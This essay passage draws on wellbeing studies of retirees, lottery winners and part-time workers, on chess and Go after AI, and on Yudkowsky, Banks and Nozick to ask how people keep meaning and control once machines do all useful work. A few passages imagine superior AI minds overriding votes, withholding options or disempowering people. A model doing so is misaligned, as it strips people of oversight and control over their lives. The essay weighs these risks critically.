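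The people who retired from a job may be the more interesting group for a post-instrumental world, because they stopped being needed at work. Their average satisfaction didn't change, but about 31% became more satisfied, 31% became less satisfied, and 38% gave the same answer as before. Some of those who became less satisfied may have missed being needed, while some who became more satisfied may have been delighted not to be. Some of those whose answer stayed the same may have lost one thing and gained another of about equal value, such as a free morning.

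A survey of life satisfaction also leaves out much of how a life feels. In a 2010 study by Knabe and others, which the working paper describes, unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people but felt about as good on average during the day. They were sadder than employed people when doing the same activity, but they made up for it by spending the working day on things they liked more than work. A hedonist could conclude that their lives were going roughly as well as employed people's and that they were mistaken to think otherwise. Someone who thinks that a person's own judgment of her life matters would say that they had lost something that pleasant experiences didn't replace.

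### Winning the lottery

Lottery winners come closer to the people in the opening case, because they have money without the stigma of unemployment. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, analyzed survey answers from 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared people who had the same chance of a big prize but, by luck, won different amounts. The survey invitation didn't mention lotteries, so that people wouldn't feel obliged to say the money had or hadn't changed their lives.

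Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This effect was small, but it showed no sign of fading after more than a decade, so hedonic adaptation doesn't seem to have erased it. The effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller and could have been zero. Most of the improvement in life satisfaction seems to have come from people being more satisfied with their finances.

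The winners didn't ruin themselves either. They spent the money slowly, and many put part of it into safe investments. So the study counts against the popular idea that unearned wealth makes people miserable.

However, most of the winners hadn't stopped working. Lindqvist and colleagues say that winners cut back only modestly, and most of the prizes were too small to live on for life. A typical player's household had about $47,000 a year after tax, so $100,000 would have replaced its income for roughly two years. Only eight people in the sample won more than a million dollars. We can't tell whether the others kept their jobs because they liked being useful or because they still needed the wages.

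The survey asked almost nothing about purpose. According to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary by SOFI, the Swedish institute where Lindqvist works, the mental health questions covered whether people felt important, but the researchers combined those answers with others about sleep, anxiety and concentration. A winner who slept better but felt less important might have had the same combined score as before.

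### One day a week

If people benefit from work because others need what they produce, we might expect someone who works forty hours a week to benefit much more than someone who works eight. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues tested how much work people need for their mental health. They used British surveys from 2009 to 2018 that covered nearly 85,000 people of working age, and looked at how each person's answers changed when their hours did. This avoids the problem that people who work long hours may have been more cheerful to begin with.

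Unemployed men who started working eight hours a week or less improved by 1.1 points on a mental health scale from 0 to 36, and women who did the same improved by 0.9. Men who started working a standard week of 36 to 40 hours improved by 1.8 points, and women by 1.2. So one day of work a week seems to provide more than half the benefit of a full week. The researchers go further and say that the number of hours makes no significant difference, since no category of hours was clearly better than all the others.

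The pattern varied between groups. Men who had been neither working nor looking for work didn't clearly improve until they worked more than 32 hours a week. When unemployed men took a job of up to eight hours a week, their life satisfaction rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. Women's rose clearly only at between 20 and 24 hours, and by little more than a tenth of a point. Kamerāde and colleagues suggest that some of these oddities come from British benefit rules, under which people can lose money by working more than 16 hours.

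These results fit the norms explanation quite well, because a man who works only on Fridays can tell people at a party that he has a job. They also fit the idea that people need to be useful, but not all day. A woman who drives the school bus on Mondays may feel for the rest of the week that the village relies on her. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, and the answer matters a great deal for the post-instrumental world. If people only need to meet their neighbors' expectations, those expectations can change, but if they need someone to rely on them for eight hours a week, those hours will be harder to find.

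Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that societies short of work should share it out, perhaps in something like the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted. This is sensible as long as there is some work to share. Once machines do all of it better, people could get their eight hours only by taking on tasks nobody needs done, or by doing needed tasks worse than a machine would.

### Happiness without purpose

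Most of these studies asked people how satisfied or distressed they were. But people who fear a world without work are often worried about losing meaning, and there is evidence that happiness and meaning don't always go together. In a 2013 paper, Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked nearly 400 American adults how happy and how meaningful their lives were. People who reported more of one usually reported more of the other. But those who found life easy and could afford what they wanted tended to be happier without finding their lives more meaningful. People who did more for others, and people who worried more, tended to report more meaning and less happiness.

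The study doesn't show that comfort removes meaning or that worry creates it. The mother who nursed her son for nine years worried about him because she loved him, and she would love him just as much if he were cured and most of her worry went away.

The same contrast appears in the recent debate about AI. *Life Matters*, a newspaper column by the Oxford economist Frey (2026), begins with Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which machines do most of the work and the state feeds and houses people who have nothing to do. Frey expects automation to make people richer on average, and so more satisfied with their lives, if they share the gains. In the column's Turkish version, *İnsanlık yapay zekâ sonrası yeni anlam kaynakları bulabilecek mi?*, he cites University of Michigan research for the claim that meaning and purpose don't rise with income the way satisfaction does. He adds that unemployment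 harms people's mental health even when they recover all their lost income, and he sees no reason to assume that people will find new sources of meaning by themselves.

He may be right that they won't find them without help. But if purpose doesn't rise with income in societies where most adults, rich and poor, still work, that doesn't tell us what would happen to purpose if they stopped. And the harm from unemployment could come largely from the norm, as the German pensioners suggest. The Financial Times article *The dystopian fantasy of uselessness* points out that in many richer countries older people, who are more likely to be retired, report more happiness than any other age group. That isn't evidence about meaning either, and they may be happier for reasons unrelated to work.

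It is also hard to know what people are reporting when they say their lives have meaning. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), a paper for the Brookings Institution, notes that writers use the word inconsistently, to mean a sense of purpose, self-fulfillment or a direction in life. On Susan Wolf's account, none of these would be enough to make a life meaningful, since the contented Sisyphus could have all of them and could give his life the highest score for meaning in a survey.

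### Chess and Go after the machines

Chess players have lived for a generation with machines that play better than they do. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat anyone alive. People have kept playing, and Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts must be idle, and the site grew fastest when people were stuck at home during the pandemic and watching *The Queen's Gambit*, a television drama about a chess prodigy. But neither the pandemic nor the show would have made much difference if machines had spoiled the game for most people.

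The best Go players have improved since computers overtook them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the moves became markedly better after the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016, and that players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. Some of this is imitation, since professionals now study with such programs, and a program is likely to rate moves highly if players learned them from similar programs. Still, the players evidently thought Go was worth studying even though programs could beat them.

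Lee lost four of his five games against AlphaGo and retired in 2019, at 36. He is the best-known example of someone who lost his motivation after losing to a machine, but other champions reacted differently. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost all three of his games against a stronger version of AlphaGo in 2017. He cried during the match but went on competing for years.

Frey accepts that people still play chess even though computers play it better, and says that they also still cook, run and make furniture. He thinks this happens where amateurs already do an activity and socialize around it, as they did with chess long before anyone made a living from it. It is less likely to happen with back-office accounting, which few people do for fun.

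Chess also differs from most useful work in that strong grandmasters can still earn a living when machines play better than they do. Spectators will pay to watch a game because the players are human, whereas an accountant's clients only want the right figures. Chess is therefore evidence that people can enjoy a skill without being the best at it, but not of how they would feel if nobody wanted the results of anything they did.

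### People whom somebody still needs

Nobody has studied a society in which no adult's work is needed. Everyone in these studies lived among people who had to work and compared themselves with them. An unemployed man in Austria sees his neighbors leave for work at seven. A lottery winner who gave up his job would have found his friends busy during the week. Life without work might be easier in a post-instrumental world, because nobody would be ashamed of having no job and friends would have time to meet. It might also be harder, because people without work could no longer spend time with people who have it, hear about their day and sometimes help them.

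Most of these people were still needed by someone, even without a job. Pensioners look after grandchildren and sick husbands, and the lottery winners still had children to care for. The studies recorded whether people had paid work, and sometimes whether they were caring for someone, but never whether anyone would have managed badly without them. So we don't know how the German pensioners would have felt if machines had also been better at looking after their grandchildren.

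The participants had also grown up expecting to work. Like Scripter's truck driver, they had an old identity to lose, so their distress may tell us very little about people whose parents and grandparents never worked. Such people might lack a kind of confidence that comes only from having had others rely on them, but a survey of former workers can't show whether they do. No survey could show whether being useless is bad for people apart from how it feels, because people who had stopped noticing a loss would give the same answers as people who had lost nothing.

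Researchers could come closer than they have to observing life without instrumental purpose. They could give everyone in one town enough money to stop working, provide machines that cook, nurse and teach, and follow the town's children for fifty years. Even then, the children would know that people outside the town still needed help, and some would probably leave to give it.

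## Arranging a world in which people's choices still count

Researchers who set up a town like that would have to decide what its machines should do when people asked for help. The machines might answer every question a child asked, or only some. They might run the town council, or leave it to people who would run it worse. Anyone arranging a whole post-instrumental world would face the same decisions, which could make people's lives go well or badly even if everybody had plenty of food and free time.

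### The extra lion

Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's main problem is its Minds, and he illustrates this with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help to free Narnia from a witch, but the lion Aslan musters the army before they arrive and defeats her himself. The children are hardly needed, and Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without the lion. In *Amputation of Destiny* he asks whether people would prefer to have the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without the Minds. He expects many would, because they would still be the "main characters" and could decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to make.

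Few people have ever been main characters in history, but a fisherman in Napoleon's time could still run his own life. Being overshadowed seems to be a different loss from no longer making decisions. A grandmaster who moves to a village overshadows the best local chess player. If a governor settles every dispute before the villagers have met to discuss it, they no longer decide anything. The second loss seems much worse, and it would still be a loss if no villager were envious.

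Yudkowsky offers two remedies: keeping vastly superior minds out of human affairs, or changing people's emotions so that they don't mind being unnecessary. He prefers the first for people who are already alive. He thinks it may be possible to build a very powerful AI that has no experiences and doesn't meddle. People could then grow into Minds themselves at their own pace and decide later whether to create other Minds.

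A machine without experiences might overshadow people just as much. Lee Sedol retired after losing to a program that hardly anyone thought was conscious. So the first remedy must depend mostly on the machine staying out of people's way. The second remedy would help the chess player but not the villagers, who would still decide nothing even if the governor no longer bothered them.

The first commenter on the essay objected that among six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind as fast as possible, and she could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. The commenter thought it would be odd to restrict her intelligence just because other people weren't ready for anyone that smart.

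Perhaps people could let their neighbor become a Mind and ask her only to leave the town's decisions alone. Similarly, nobody stops an Olympic runner from training, but she shouldn't enter the races at a primary school sports day. If the neighbor refused, though, nobody in the town could make her comply, so something at least as powerful as she is would have to enforce the limit. Yudkowsky's first remedy therefore has to mean limiting what superior minds do, not excluding them from the world, at least once people can become them.

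The limit also needs Yudkowsky's exception for problems that hurt people. The superior mind should step in when someone is dying but not when someone is designing a garden, and many cases will fall in between.

### Supervising the shoe factory

Banks's alternative keeps the Minds but lets people supervise the factories as much as they want. He thought one of the most important tasks in running a contented society was to balance people's freedom against their need to feel that they contribute.

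Suppose a man supervises a shoe factory, and a Mind corrects all his mistakes before any shoes leave the building. He has no real control over the shoes. If the Mind lets his mistakes stand, and the town has to wear ugly shoes for a month, his choices matter. So adjusting the amount of supervision gives people a real say only if the Mind lets some of their mistakes stand. That is acceptable for the color of shoes, but not for train brakes, where a mistake could kill people.

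In the Culture, anyone can call for a vote on anything, and everyone the result may affect can take part, including the machines. A machine usually carries out the decision, so a town can choose its own shoes, even ugly ones, without employing anyone to make them. People take turns helping, mostly as go-betweens, and the Culture tries to give the least power to those who want it most.

But a vote matters only if somebody respects the result. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any machine seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI gradually supplied these things, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people, and voting and consumer choice might lose their force too. For example, a king who needs farmers'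 sons for his army has a reason to listen to farmers, and he loses that reason when he can buy an army of machines.

If this is right, being needed gives people bargaining power, which is useful to them regardless of whether it also gives them meaning or self-respect. A woman who would happily never work again may still have good reason to worry about a world that could manage without her. The Culture's citizens have no such power and depend on the Minds continuing to like them.

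One of Yudkowsky's readers drew almost the opposite conclusion from the novels. He thought people needed the Minds to protect them from other people, since someone will always want to overthrow a society that benefits everyone. Both dangers seem real, and a machine powerful enough to stop anyone from seizing power could also ignore an election.

### The thousand-dollar question, with more zeros

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes learning that the usual reason courts follow precedent is that people need to know what the law will do before they sign a contract or start a business. He had assumed the reason was respect for the past, which seemed foolish to him because later judges should know more. If the law is meant to be predictable, it doesn't have to make the world perfect, because it lets people improve their own lives.

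He thinks something similar about help from a much stronger mind. People may rely on it so heavily that they stop trying, as some heirs with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund do. The help may also break the connection between what people choose and what happens to them.

His example of the second problem is an AI that wants a woman to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. This looks like very little help. But if it had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Compare an AI that simply gives her $1,000,000 whatever she is going to do:

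| What she earns | Total if the AI tops her up | Total if the AI gives a flat million |
|---|---|---|
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The second AI gives her far more money but leaves her more control, because every dollar she earns adds to her total. With the first AI, she ends up with the same amount whatever she does.

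Yudkowsky also gives the opposing view, that the first AI handed over $250 and left, and she did the rest. It is strange to say that she has less control over her life because of what the AI would have done if she had been lazy. But people do care about help that was planned but never needed. A boy who wins a race would be upset to learn that his father had been ready to trip the other runners if he fell behind.

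Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better rules that are the same for everyone. Gravity already works this way, so people learn how it behaves and design airplanes accordingly, rather than praying for an exception. He thinks a powerful helper might do least harm by giving people a world with kinder rules and then leaving them to run their own lives. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests, for example, that penalties for mistakes should be more proportionate. Someone who touched a hot stove might get a blister, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair for looking away for two seconds.

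One reader doubted that rules could be both kind and simple, because a rule that protects people from the worst results of carelessness seems to need something intelligent to decide what counts as careless, and people would then be living under a ruler again. Yudkowsky replied that a judge's reasoning is complicated too, but people can predict it because they reason in much the same way. He would like the whole law to be short enough for one person to read in a month. Some protective rules might not need a judge. For example, if broken spines healed in a year, as broken arms heal in a couple of months, people would still have a reason to be careful.

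Stable rules also make it more important to get the rules right at the start. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target, because a free and wealthy civilization could still miss most of its potential value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating minds that run on computers. If they are right, it would be dangerous to fix the rules permanently. Courts keep the law fairly stable but still overrule old decisions now and then. People can plan around rules that change slowly, as long as they hear about the changes in time.

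### Bows, flutes and village rules

Yudkowsky also thinks people should be able to do more for themselves. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, our ancestors strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while people now depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. Civilization currently needs this specialization, but people with plenty to spare could spend more of their lives acquiring new abilities.

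One reader of the summary replied that most people would rather buy good tools from an expert and get on with what they enjoy. This seems right about many tools, since a cellist doesn't need to build her own cello. The same reader also argued that specialists get more done, but this matters much less when machines do everything that needs doing. Another reader pointed out that our ancestors divided their work too, and that some used slaves to do it.

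The rule is more convincing if it is about what people are able to do. A man whose bicycle chain comes off can put it back on and keep riding. If a sealed machine breaks down, he can only ask another machine for help. Being able to make repairs gives him more control over his afternoon, even if he never wants to make them.

People also have more control over rules when they can talk to whoever makes them. In *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky starts from the work of the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who compared brain proportions with group sizes in 36 genera of primates and extended the trend to humans. Dunbar estimated a natural group size of 148, with a range from 100 to 230. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to take the number literally. Hunter-gatherer bands usually have 30 to 50 members, and teams in one online game were most closely connected at about 50.

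His main point doesn't depend on the exact number. In a band of fifty, a woman who hates a rule can argue with the person who made it. If that fails, she can leave with her more sensible friends and gather nuts somewhere else. In a large country she probably can't do either. He says leaving is hard because of the cost of equipment and the difficulty of replacing a whole web of contacts. In a post-instrumental world, machines could give her group everything it needed to start again, but she would still have to persuade her friends to come.

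Yudkowsky adds that it is easier to be the best at something in a small community. He mentions a survey in which Harvard students said they would rather earn $50,000 while their peers earned $25,000 than $100,000 while their peers earned $200,000. But the best singer in a village of fifty can still hear recordings of better singers, and these may keep her from being happy with her place in the village.

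Small communities can also be oppressive. Yudkowsky reports that the Hutterites, a religious group who farm together, split their settlements when they reached 150 people because peer pressure couldn't control a larger group, which implies that it could control a smaller one. The Culture has no laws, and it punishes bad manners by not inviting people to parties. That punishment is mild on an Orbital with billions of inhabitants, but it would be severe in a village where everyone goes to the same party.

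### The grandmother's letters

In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky argues that an extra option can harm people, even though they can ignore it, because they aren't perfectly rational. People feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, so someone who chooses one dessert from a menu of fourteen may mind giving up the other thirteen.

This is the weaker part of his case. One reader pointed to later research that found no significant effect of this kind, and another said that being anxious about a choice isn't the same as being worse off. Econlib (2004) asks which choices a critic would remove to make people happier. With desserts, for example, it is hard to name one that should be removed.

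Yudkowsky's better example adds only one option, a side corridor in a computer game that leads straight past all the enemies and gives players everything they would have earned by fighting them. He thinks the game would be less fun even for players who never used the corridor, as long as they could always see it. A reader who played *Skyrim* on a hard setting said he was tempted to lower the difficulty after every difficult battle.

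Suppose two sisters find a box of their grandmother's letters, written in a shorthand she invented with a friend. They spend their winter evenings trying to work it out. By Christmas they can read the days of the week and the name of a man nobody in the family has heard of. They badly want to know who he was, and working out the shorthand is the only way to find out.

Suppose that a machine in the kitchen would read the whole box aloud if either of them asked. The shorthand is just as hard as before, and they can still work on it, but spending their evenings that way now delays finding out about the man. The older sister, who cares more about him than about the puzzle, may find it silly to wait until March. If she asks the machine in secret, the younger one will be working with someone who is only pretending not to know. Even if neither asks, they have to decide not to again after every bad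 evening.

The last page of a detective story is a less harmful shortcut, because readers care who the murderer was only as part of the story, while the sisters care about a real man. Shortcuts seem to do most harm when people want the answer as well as the search, as they do in much of the work they find most absorbing.

A cure is the extreme case, because researchers couldn't decently keep looking for one themselves while patients waited. If the letters might help the sisters find a half-brother who is old and alone, the sisters should ask the machine tonight too.

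Otherwise they can change the arrangement. They might tell the machine not to read the letters before Easter unless they both ask. They would then have their puzzle back, and nobody would have taken a choice away from them, because they gave it up themselves. (It would still help if their brother didn't ask the machine and tell them the answer over lunch.)

### Locks for dangerous options

Some options are much worse than spoiled puzzles. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, repeats a summary of Yudkowsky's warning about a world where a single failure of will in a lifetime could lead to permanent addiction or a badly edited brain. Yudkowsky's example is the Golden Oecumene, the society in John C. Wright's novels, where wise machines give people almost anything they ask for.

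Long lives make this more dangerous. Suppose a woman sees such an offer every day and has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of accepting it each time. Over four hundred years she will see it about 146,000 times, and the probability that she always refuses is (1 − 1/100,000)^146,000, or about 23%. About three in four people like her would eventually accept and ruin their lives, even though they almost always choose sensibly.

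Yudkowsky suggests that the more dangerous an option is, the harder it should be to reach. People who want to alter their own brains might have to learn the neuroscience first, in the hope that anyone clever enough to make the changes would also be clever enough not to make them badly. Several readers objected that many doctors understand morphine and still become addicted to it, and that it can be easier to learn how to make a change than how to repair one. Another reader preferred a contract that would let a person appoint a guardian on a good day, with the power to stop them on a bad one.

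Banks took a more relaxed view. He argued that if most of the Culture's people chose to spend their lives drugged, their society would know that something was wrong with reality and could try to improve it. A society that locked the drugs away would never find out. This is a good argument for allowing choices that people can reverse, such as taking Banks's drugs, which are not addictive. It doesn't work for options that destroy the person who tries them, because the society would learn of the problem too late to help them. So how tightly a society restricts an option should probably depend more on whether people can undo the choice than on how foolish it is.

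### Partners made to order

*Interpersonal Entanglement* begins with a joke from an internet chat channel that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a great improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky half agrees, and says a vision of the future should at least be more fun than this. But he doesn't want people to have artificially perfect lovers, because he thinks other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and sympathy makes dealing with them unlike operating a machine. Someone who no longer needed other people would have a simpler and poorer life.

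A man whose partner always wants to see the film he has chosen never has to persuade her or give way, and he never discovers that he likes a kind of film he wouldn't have chosen. If she has no experiences, he is also alone, whether or not he feels it. If she does, somebody has created a person to suit him, which seems worse.

This isn't much comfort to a man of seventy whom nobody has ever loved. Yudkowsky accepts that many people's wants don't match what others are like, and suggests changing both slightly so that people could find each other with some effort. Until that worked, an artificial companion might be better for the man than living alone. The rule seems more important for people of twenty, who might otherwise never learn to live with another person.

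The nudging would alter people's minds, which Yudkowsky usually wants to leave until after changing their surroundings. He also prefers small changes to minds over large ones. He thinks tampering with emotions is more difficult and raises more ethical problems, and that people can't easily imagine the results. Changes to minds can also be harder to reverse. If a town moves its market and everyone hates the new site, they can move it back, but people who remove their envy and lose their ambition along with it may no longer care enough to put it right.

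The rule has exceptions. A severely depressed woman shouldn't have to wait for her neighbors to redesign the town. Changing the surroundings also affects everyone who lives in them, while a person who alters her own mind mainly affects herself. If one man can't bear to lose at chess, it may be fairer for him to work on his temper than for the village to stop holding tournaments.

### Who may withhold an option?

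The sisters locked their own letters away, but Yudkowsky sometimes imagines a superior mind deciding which options to offer people. The first comment on *Harmful Options* asked whom people should trust to remove their choices, and whether anyone may do it without their trust. Yudkowsky answered that adults are very rarely justified in doing this to other adults, but that parents may do it to their children, because parents know far more, they usually care about their children, and people have long experience of how this works. He didn't claim that a superintelligence would be to adults as parents are to children, but the comparison is hard to avoid. Another reader found it creepy to hear such ideas from someone who hoped to build an AI that would be in charge.

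A machine differs from a parent in two important ways. Children grow up and can then tell whether their parents were right, whereas people might never catch up with the machine. Other adults can also check on parents. If a machine withheld something from everyone, people couldn't easily tell whether it was protecting or controlling them, since it might behave the same way in both cases.

It matters whether the machine forbids something or just doesn't offer it. A pharmacist who doesn't hand out morphine to schoolchildren hasn't taken away anyone's freedom. So the machine needs much less justification for not offering people a perfect imaginary world than for destroying one they have built. But this distinction can't settle every case. A machine that had a cure for a disease and didn't mention it would be doing something terrible, even though it forbade nothing.

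In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick answers that people differ too much for one set of rules to be best for all of them. He therefore proposed a framework in which people could found many kinds of communities, join any that would accept them, and leave when they liked. No community could impose its way of life on another, but each could be as strict internally as its members wanted. The sisters could move to a village whose machines never answered questions, while someone who found this absurd could live in a different community nearby.

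This deals with much of the objection from paternalism, because the people living without an option would have chosen to do so. It also helps the sisters in a way Nozick didn't discuss. The answer to their puzzle is now half a day away by train instead of in the kitchen, so they could still get it if they had to, but they wouldn't have to refuse it every evening.

Nozick recognized that children, who don't choose where they are born, would need to learn about life elsewhere. Illness is a harder problem, because a woman in the village without answers who developed a lung disease could leave to be cured but might not be welcome back. It would be better if every village had to let its people leave for treatment and return. Being free to leave also wouldn't protect people in a village devoted to some irresistible pleasure, because they could no longer imagine wanting anything else.

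Banks's Culture has something like this framework. The ships and habitats that voted against its great war split off as the Peace faction, much of which never rejoined. Individuals can leave too, but they lose the Culture's technology, and Contact makes sure they don't start with too great an advantage over the people they join. Otherwise, someone who left could use that advantage to rule a poorer planet.

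Someone has to make sure people can leave their communities, and in a world with superior minds, one of those minds would probably do it. This is a smaller job than managing people's lives, and people could check it fairly easily by trying to leave. But a right to leave doesn't oblige any other community to accept them. The framework could guarantee an unpopular man a house and a doctor, but he would still need somebody to want him as a neighbor.
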